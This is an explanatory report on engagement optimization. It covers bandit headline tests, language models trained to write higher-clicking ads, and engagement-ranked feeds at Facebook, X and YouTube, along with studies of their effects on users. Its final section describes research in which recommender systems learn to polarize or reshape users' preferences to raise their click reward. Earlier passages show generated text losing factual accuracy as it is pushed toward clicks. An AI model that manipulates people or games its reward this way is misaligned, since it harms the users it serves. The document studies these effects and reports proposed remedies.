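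In simulations, LOLA drew about 9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test when there were 50 viewers per headline, and 5% more when there were 1,000. Its advantage over plain UCB fell from 7% to 2%, because with more viewers UCB had time to learn what LOLA's model had predicted. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the simulations treated each headline's measured click-through rate as its true rate and so ignored the winner's curse.

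### From choosing headlines to writing them

LOLA still chooses among headlines that people wrote. Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025) point out in *TextBO* that bandit methods for advertising start from a fixed set of candidates, whereas a language model can use earlier results to write new candidates.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a model Meta trained to suggest new versions of an advertiser's text. The training data came from advertisers who had run several texts with the same image and target audience. Jiang and colleagues assembled about 7 million pairs of these ads and marked the ad in each pair with the higher click-through rate as preferred.

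They used the pairs to train a preference model, which gives each text a score r. The probability that text 1 beats text 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two ads with equal scores have even odds of winning, and an ad that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then made AdLlama more likely to write high-scoring text, with penalties for excessive length and for departing too far from its starting model. Jiang and colleagues present the method as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with thousands of Facebook users "rating" each ad by clicking or not.

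The preference model was right about only 57% of pairs it had not seen in training. Even so, in a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 advertisers and 640,000 ad variations, advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those with an earlier model trained to imitate sample ads (roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%). The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%, and the test did not compare AdLlama with human writers.

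A later system at Meta combines a language model with a bandit algorithm. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) tested 50 versions of a promotional email on 5.1 million recipients. People wrote ten, and a language model wrote the other forty, guided by a preference model trained on earlier A/B tests. Thompson sampling then divided the recipients among the 50 versions.

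The best AI-written version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and the top six were all AI-written. Two further experiments produced similar gaps of 46.7% and 36.2%. But the model wrote forty of the versions and people wrote only ten, so even if they wrote equally well, the model would take all of the top six places about a quarter of the time. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the average human-written one, so the typical AI version was unremarkable.

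The preference model also failed to identify the winner. The version it ranked first finished 43rd, and the version that won was 19th in its ranking. The successful approach was to produce many candidates and select among them based on recipients' behavior. In a simulation based on the results, Thompson sampling and an equal split were equally good at finding a version better than any human one, but Thompson sampling reduced regret by almost two-thirds.

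The Chinese company Baidu has applied the same approach to a feed with about 100 million daily users. In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a headline-writing model on 8 million pairs of headlines with different click-through rates. Thompson sampling gathers the first data on each new headline, and then a personalized ranker takes over, using data such as the user's age, education, estimated spending and recent interests. Compared with the original headlines, the full system raised click-through by 2.57% and time spent by 0.87%. A version with the same headline-writing model but an ordinary bandit instead of the personalized ranker raised click-through by 2.28%, so here too most of the improvement in click-through didn't require a model of the individual.

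Optimizing these systems too strongly for predicted clicks can also make their text worse. When Chen and colleagues removed the reward for factual accuracy, the predicted click score rose from 11.4 to 12.8, but a measure of consistency with the article fell from 80 to 47. AdLlama's text became repetitive or irrelevant after too much training, although its score kept rising. Jiang and colleagues therefore monitored a second preference model and human ratings, and chose a version from before the decline. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses a clickbait detector to restrain the model as it makes a headline more engaging.

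### Rewards that come late or never

A bandit algorithm needs its reward soon enough to adjust what the next batch of viewers sees, which favors clicks over slower outcomes. Jiang and colleagues regard purchases as the real goal of advertising but trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Lee and colleagues report how many people opened the emails but not how many bought anything, and they warn that their method may not suit goals that take a long time to observe.

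Suppose the headline that gets three extra clicks per thousand viewers also leads one reader per thousand to cancel a subscription two months later. The bandit records the extra clicks within minutes and shows the headline to more people. The cancellations arrive long after the story is gone, and the publisher would struggle to trace them to the headline because the bandit will have shown the alternative to relatively few people. An A/B test with equal arms leaves two large groups to compare later, if the company has kept a record of who saw which headline.

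Other outcomes are never logged. Ye and colleagues could not estimate the revenue from LOLA's extra clicks because they had no data connecting the two. They suggest that publishers worried about clickbait could use time spent on the article as the reward instead of clicks. That would penalize headlines whose readers leave at once, but it would not detect when a reader spends ten minutes on an article and comes away misinformed.

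## What did engagement-ranked feeds promote?

News sites use bandit algorithms to choose among a few headlines or articles that editors have approved. Social platforms receive far more posts each day than anyone could read, and they have no editors to narrow the choice. Their engagement-ranked feeds show each user first the posts they seem most likely to click, watch, share or comment on.

### How software ranks a feed

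When someone opens X, known as Twitter until July 2023, the software starts by gathering candidates. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the version that the company published in March 2023. It collected about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and a simple model narrowed the pool. A neural network then used several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement to estimate how likely this user was to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software combined these estimates into one score,

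score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of reaction i and wᵢ is its weight, the number of points the company gives that reaction. Finally, it sorted the posts by score, with some adjustments, such as stopping one author from filling the feed.

The ranking system forecasts the probability of each reaction, and the company sets the weights by judging how much each reaction is worth. In 2023 Twitter gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so a 1% chance of a reply added as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like.

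What a feed promotes depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a holiday photo and a political argument could each appear at the top of one user's feed.

| | Holiday photo | Political argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of an angry reaction | 0.1% | 2% |
| Score if every reaction is worth 1 point | **0.111** | 0.080 |
| Score if a comment is worth 30 points instead | 0.401 | **0.660** |
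| Score if an angry reaction is worth 5 points instead | 0.115 | **0.160** |

With equal weights, the photo ranks first. The argument ranks above it once a comment counts for more than about four likes, or an angry reaction for more than about 2.6. The user and the forecasts are the same in every row.

Companies use A/B tests to choose the weights and evaluate new prediction models, judging each change by averages such as time spent or return visits.

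Unlike a plain headline test, these systems hold a great deal of data on each user. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped. The objective and the weights still come from population averages. The software may correctly predict that one user will comment on news from her hometown and another on posts that infuriate him, but both comments earn the same points.

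Feeds are therefore a mixed case, because they use forecasts about individuals to pursue a goal set for everyone. Even these forecasts rely on how similar users responded to similar posts, and they are not very accurate. According to Narayanan, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. He argues that recommendation algorithms are most powerful in the aggregate, where they reliably identify what will appeal to large numbers of people.

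### YouTube: from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate. Uploaders choose the title and thumbnail image, so they could raise a video's ranking without improving the video. Narayanan writes that clickbait thumbnails, including sexualized images, became ubiquitous, and that YouTube responded by switching to expected watch time.

A video's expected watch time is the probability of a click multiplied by the average time people watch after clicking. Suppose 10% of users click on a misleading thumbnail and leave after ten seconds, while 4% click on an honest one and stay for five minutes. Ranking by clicks would put the misleading video first, but ranking by watch time would put the honest one first, because it averages twelve seconds of viewing each time YouTube shows it, compared with one second for the misleading video.

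Watch time reflected what people did after they clicked, but an hour they regretted still counted as much as an hour that taught them something. Any such measure also favors some formats. TikTok gives weight to whether people finish a video, and videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate the app after it allowed longer ones. Narayanan suggests this may be because short videos are easier to finish.

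### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

In 2010, Facebook's feed formula involved no machine learning. Engineers decided by hand how much a photo should count compared with a text post. By 2018, software was predicting each user's reactions, and engineers mainly decided how much each type of reaction counted.

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") to the "like" button. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that, from 2017, Facebook's algorithm gave each reaction five times the weight of a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so indicated a stronger emotional response. One employee warned that favoring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was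 possible.

Facebook made a much larger change in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favor interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, found a second motive in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were writing fewer original posts, and staff feared users might eventually leave.

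Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. In August 2018 tests, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

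Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

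Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of 2018. But political parties in several countries told Facebook much the same thing. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". The parties had reason to blame Facebook for their tone, but Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from the company's data. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2019, according to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*, they also confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

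A/B tests of the new feed would have missed part of this harm. They compare users who have the new ranking with users who have the old one, but a party that starts writing angrier posts writes them for both groups. This makes both groups' feeds worse without changing the difference between them.

Facebook reversed the change piece by piece:

- **Reshares.** The ranking gave extra weight to posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information limited the spread of false posts, and Facebook did so in spring 2020.
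- **The wider fix.** In April 2020 the integrity team, whose job was to improve the quality of content, proposed extending that change to other subjects. According to the team leader's notes, Zuckerberg was open to a test but said "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The metric had become the condition for repairing the damage it caused.
- **Political posts.** In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content.
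- **Angry reactions.** Facebook eventually cut their weight to zero. This had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a summary of the *Washington Post* investigation.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", many of which had been growing for decades. He was surely right, but the documents support the narrower claim that the new weights rewarded hostile posts and that some publishers and parties noticed and supplied more of them.

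### Comparing the feed with its alternative

To measure what ranking adds, researchers need to know what users would have seen without it. Twitter offered a comparison because users could switch to a chronological feed of the newest tweets from accounts they followed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds for 806 American users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and, for each one, judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

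The results below give the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings varied among the chronological tweets. Positive numbers mean the engagement-ranked feed scored higher.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

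The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (both by 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (by 0.17). Readers also felt slightly happier (by 0.12), so the ranking strengthened emotions in general, but anger increased most.

The last row of the table is the most important. Participants liked the political tweets that the algorithm selected less than those in the chronological feed, so the algorithm was not simply giving users what they wanted when it promoted angry political tweets.

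Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed. Considered preferences can therefore be partisan too, and a feed that follows them may show users less from people they disagree with.

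The study has some limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, whereas users normally scroll past many of them. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

### What later audits added

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the posts in each person's ranked feed with those from accounts the person followed. X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that matched them (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). The researchers point to replies to explain why a feed would select posts that people say they don't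 want.

People tended to like posts they agreed with and reply to posts they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to a summary on Slashdot (2026), but appeared to influence the ranking disproportionately. The effect was stronger for Democrats than for Republicans. The researchers attribute this in Fast Company Middle East to Democrats objecting more to the posts they replied to. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had since adjusted the algorithm and cut recommendations of such posts by a factor of ten, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

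Li and Gao, by contrast, class replies as thoughtful responses, because writing one takes more effort than tapping a button. Among tweets with the same total engagement in their collection about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the engagement for tweets that linked to low-credibility sources and 46% for tweets that linked to high-credibility ones. This suggests that giving replies a high weight should help reliable sources, whereas the evidence from Epstein and colleagues suggests that it promotes posts people object to.

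Giving replies a heavy weight can promote both provocative posts and reliable sources, since an article from a reliable newspaper can also make readers furious. If it does, no single weight for replies will work well. X had cut the weight from 13.5 to 5.0 by August 2026, which may reduce provocation but also take an advantage away from reliable sources. When Li and Gao simulated X's ranking, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to others, and sometimes increased it.

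Other audits have examined political slant. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 X accounts for 24 days after the US election of November 2024, with a language model operating each account as one of 14 fictional personas. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed, but not significantly more left-leaning ones. Changing an account's apparent age, gender or location made little difference on average, although the effects varied between personas. Accounts run by software may not behave like people, but according to Nature Asia (2026), a separate study in *Nature* also found that X's algorithm favored conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets.

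These findings don't show that anyone at X set out to favor one side. A political slant could arise because one side's posts drew more of the reactions the formula rewarded, or because of choices outsiders can't see.

### A language model as the ranker

In January 2026, X published a new version of its ranking system, built on the same kind of neural network as its chatbot, Grok. The network uses a user's past engagement to predict how that user will react to each new post. X says in its documentation that it has removed every hand-designed input and most of its rules of thumb. But the final score is still a weighted combination of the predicted reactions, so X is using a more capable model to pursue the same kind of goal.

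A trained network is also harder to inspect than a list of rules. Twitter's 2023 code had an explicit rule that multiplied the scores of paying "verified" authors by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that these boosts no longer operated in the code X released in 2025, before the new ranker. The ranking model still received an author's verified status as an input, but the code did not show whether this raised or lowered the score. The same release set all 30 weights for different reactions to zero, and the real values were stored elsewhere.

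In August 2026 X published the weights too, along with parts of the system that outsiders can run, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. This should make audits easier, although outsiders still can't confirm that X uses the published code. Milli and colleagues collected their data in 2023, and Morosini and colleagues in 2024, so neither study can show whether the new ranker promotes the same kinds of posts.

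### Does engagement track value?

Platforms reply that people engage with what matters to them, since nobody has to comment or come back the next day. In one of Facebook's training videos, an employee said, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

There is some evidence that ranked feeds gave users what they wanted. The television station KEYT reported that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used the answers to check and adjust its ranking weights. In Twitter's own randomized experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Even in the audit by Milli and colleagues, participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall.

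This evidence is weaker than it looks. People in Facebook's survey cared more about whom they were interacting with than about the type of interaction, which supports giving extra points to interactions with close friends but is a poor argument for making any comment worth 30 likes. The survey also asked about interactions in general, so it didn't distinguish a friend's comment under a baby photo from the quarrels that the new ranking encouraged. Measuring time spent can't resolve the question either, because the dispute is about whether people value that time.

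Engagement seems to be a weak guide to what users value, and political content that gets more engagement can be content they value less. Facebook came to accept part of this. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking the feed, said in 2021 that the disadvantages of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

### When impulse and judgment conflict

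*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a user with two sets of preferences that may conflict. One set is impulsive and responds to whatever is on the screen, while the other is considered and reflects what the user actually wants. The platform would like to serve the considered preferences, but it can only observe behavior, which both sets produce.

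A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose someone opens an app to read five updates from friends, which are worth 10 units to her in total. Every post after that wastes time worth 1 unit. After each post, there is a probability p that the next one tempts her to keep scrolling. Otherwise, she thinks about it and closes the app. On average she scrolls through p/(1 − p) unwanted posts, so the visit is worth

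10 − p/(1 − p)

If p is 0.5, she reads six posts on average and the visit is worth 9 units. The platform could increase her average to nine posts in two ways. It could find three more updates that she values as much as the others, which would increase the visit's value to 15 units. Or it could make the feed more tempting, raising p to 0.8, which would reduce the visit's value to 6 units. An A/B test that counted posts read would score both changes equally, even though the second would leave her worse off.

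Now suppose the platform keeps making the feed more tempting. At p = 0.9 she reads 14 posts, and the visit is worth only 1 unit. Just above 0.909 the visit's value falls below zero. If she can foresee this, she stops opening the app, and her reading drops from more than 14 posts to none. Kleinberg and colleagues show that their model produces both long sessions that bring little benefit and engagement that rises steadily until the user abruptly quits.

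The threat of quitting protects users only if they decide deliberately whether to open the app. Someone who opens it out of habit may never quit, even if the visits are worth little to them.

Average engagement can also rise when some users do leave. Suppose the friends' updates are worth 8 units to a fifth of users and 10 to the rest. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, that fifth quits, because a visit would now leave them worse off. The others go from 9 posts to 14, so the average across everyone, including those who quit, still rises from 9 to 11.2. A company that watched only this average would record a 24% gain in engagement and ship the change.

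## How much did feeds and tests change people?

Kleinberg and colleagues' model describes how a feed could keep people longer while benefiting them less. Only experiments on real users can measure how much this happened. Randomized trials have found that feeds clearly affect how much time people spend on them, and that their effects on mood and beliefs are mostly small. Few trials have tested whether feeds have lasting effects on what people want.

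### One extra voter in 256

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a notice at the top of the feed for nearly every American adult who logged in. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that about 60 million users saw a message urging them to vote, a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,000 saw the same notice without the faces, and 613,000 saw no notice. To find out who actually voted, the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

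Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the version of the message with faces than among those who saw no message. This is a net gain of one voter for every 256 people who saw that version. The version without faces had no detectable effect.

Multiplying 0.39% by 60 million gives 234,000 extra votes, but Bond and colleagues claimed only about 60,000. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, explain the method:

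extra votes = effect × matched users who saw the message ÷ share of voters covered by the records

The records came from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so the national estimate for 2010 is 0.0039 × 6.3 million ÷ 0.40, or about 61,000 votes. This estimate is cautious because it leaves out any effect on users whom the researchers could not match. It is also uncertain, because the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72 points, which would mean from under 10,000 to about 110,000 votes.

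The message seems to have added more votes through friends than it did directly. Each close friend who received it raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points, and the average user had about ten close friends. Bond and colleagues estimated this indirect effect at 280,000 votes, for a total of 340,000, or 0.14% of the voting-age population.

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. The raw difference in turnout was 0.17 percentage points, which could have been chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised it to 0.24 points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.44. The estimate was lower than in 2010, but the number of direct extra votes rose to about 90,000 because Facebook had grown.

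The count therefore reflects the size of the audience as much as the power of the message. A few hundred thousand votes could decide a close election if they favored one side (George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes). But the people who voted because of the notice were presumably close to voting already, and nothing in these results suggests that Facebook could get someone determined not to vote to the polls.

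### Time

The clearest effect of engagement-ranked feeds is that people use the platforms more, which is what companies optimized the feeds for. Around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). The experiment had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. Those with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there.

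X shows the same pattern. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised an engagement index by 0.14 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile.

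People would rather not spend some of this time. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 smartphone users, paying some of them for three weeks to cut down on social media and a few similar apps. Those who were paid used the apps 56 fewer minutes a day during those weeks and 19 fewer in the three weeks after, which suggests that use is partly habit.

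Other participants got no such payment, only a tool for limiting their own future use. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who already used the apps as much as they wanted would have no reason to set a limit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted these results to a model of habit and temptation, and concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Unlike the 22-minute reduction, that figure depends on the model. Neither number isolates the effect of ranking, because friends' messages and phone notifications also tempt people.

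### Mood

Facebook's most famous experiment on mood lasted one week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, changed the feeds of 689,003 users. For some, the software left out a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others a share of those with negative words. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote. (The journal later published an expression of concern about consent.)

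When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points and the share of negative words fell by 0.07. Participants who posted anything wrote about 200 words each that week, so a drop of 0.1 points means one fewer positive word every five weeks. Hiding positive posts also reduced how much people wrote by about 3%, a more noticeable effect.

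Words are an indirect measure of mood. Someone whose friends are having a bad week may keep her good news to herself and feel no worse. Kramer and colleagues argue that people were not simply copying what they saw, because hiding negative posts also led people to use more positive words, but tact could also produce that pattern. The same doubt applies to *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014), which used the weather as a natural experiment. Rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it was not raining. For each person the rain affected directly, one or two others changed what they wrote.

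*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which people reported how they felt. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. They offered 27% of these users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so that everyone went through a deactivation.

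People who left Facebook for the longer period scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, which would move the median user to the 52nd percentile. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. For Instagram the gain was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Instagram's effect appeared larger for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, and puts the average gain across such studies at 0.05.

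About three-quarters of the time participants would have spent on Facebook went to other apps, as did all of the time they would have spent on Instagram. The experiment therefore largely compares these two platforms with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and would not detect any harm they all share.

### Beliefs and attitudes

The 2020 election studies, which academics ran jointly with Meta, found almost no change in political attitudes. The chronological feed changed what people saw, but Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reported no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing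 less about current events, but their opinions did not detectably change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

Even leaving the platform changed little. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results of the deactivation experiment. People who left Facebook took less part in politics (by 0.167 standard deviations), mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. They also knew less about recent news events (by 0.098 standard deviations). The effects on polarization, turnout and trust in the election were all close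 to zero.

These trials were good at ruling out large effects but not very small ones, so "close to zero" needs some care. The deactivation experiment could measure turnout only to within about 1.6 percentage points, four times the effect of Facebook's 2010 notice. Its estimate for hostility between parties is consistent with a reduction of up to 0.062 standard deviations. That hostility has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year in the United States since 1978, so six weeks off Facebook could have reversed almost three years of growth without the effect being statistically significant.

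*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that exposure to hostile political posts affected how people felt about the other party. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension for ten days. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some users and inserted extra ones for others.

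After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with roughly three years of the long-term trend in such feelings. The estimates are imprecise, with plausible values from almost nothing to more than four degrees, but the two halves of the experiment found effects of similar size in opposite directions, which is reassuring. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X.

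This result may be compatible with those from Meta's platforms, because Piccardi and colleagues changed only the factor they suspected of having an effect, while switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, the switch reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these changes may have canceled out.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking, which favored conservative posts, and also found that it changed opinions. The effect depended on which feed people used before. The table shows the effect of switching feeds, compared with keeping the same one.

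| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
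| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with all questions combined. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change. In a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than views on current issues.

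### What remained afterwards

On X, switching off the ranked feed did not reverse its effect on people's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed discovered conservative activists there and followed them, so the activists' posts would still appear after someone switched back to the chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who had not.

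This could explain why the Meta experiments found so little effect. Their participants had used ranked feeds for years, and after switching to a chronological feed they still followed all the accounts they had added in that time. It also means that an effect can last without a lasting change of mind, because part of it is stored in the user's list of followed accounts.

The difference between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off may instead reflect who was using each feed to begin with. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, because X's default was the ranked one. They were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. The difference remains after adjusting for such traits, but people who opt out of a default may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, and may react differently to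 the same posts.

Other effects faded. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people shown fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling, and people shown more reported about five points more. But in a survey after the experiment, the groups' emotions did not differ significantly.

The best evidence of a lasting change in what people want is about how much they want to use the apps themselves. After the payments for deactivation ended, people who had left Facebook for six weeks spent 23% less time on it than the control group, and people who had left Instagram spent 15% less. This suggests, as do the habits in *Digital Addiction*, that using an app now makes people want to use it more later.

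### Would a recommender learn to change its users?

So far, any change in users has been a side effect of ranking. Some computer scientists, including Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019), argue that a recommender could come to change users because doing so raises its score. A recommender rewarded for clicks can get more of them by learning what people like or by making people easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views may be more predictable, in which case the software would push users toward extremes.

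The argument is about reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Suppose a user is in the mood for sport half the time and for politics the other half, and clicks only on posts that suit her mood. A recommender that cannot detect her mood gets 50 clicks from every 100 posts. Now suppose she would click on only 20% of posts about a political feud, but seeing ten of them would leave her in the mood for politics 90% of the time. Those ten posts bring 2 clicks instead of 5, but the next 90 posts, all political, bring 81, for a total of 83.

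A recommender that chooses each post for its own chance of a click will never show the feud, but one that maximizes total clicks over 100 posts will show it if it learns by trial and error that doing so raises the total. The second recommender can polarize people without anyone programming it to.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender system for political content. Their algorithm consistently learned to polarize the simulated users with its early recommendations, then show them posts that matched their new views.

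In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike cast doubt on whether it is safe to reward only the next click. They trained systems on immediate rewards alone, but added an outer process that repeatedly replaced the worst-performing versions with copies of the best. In simulations, this could bring back the incentive for systems to change their environment, which the short-term rewards were meant to remove. The outer process copied versions that happened to change their environment in ways that earned more reward. A company does something similar when it runs A/B tests for several weeks and keeps the ranking with the highest engagement, even if the ranking software itself only predicts the next reaction.

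Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) looked for a remedy in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They used records of past behavior to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They penalized recommenders for shifting preferences away from how they would have developed without interference. In simulations, this avoided manipulative behavior while keeping users engaged.

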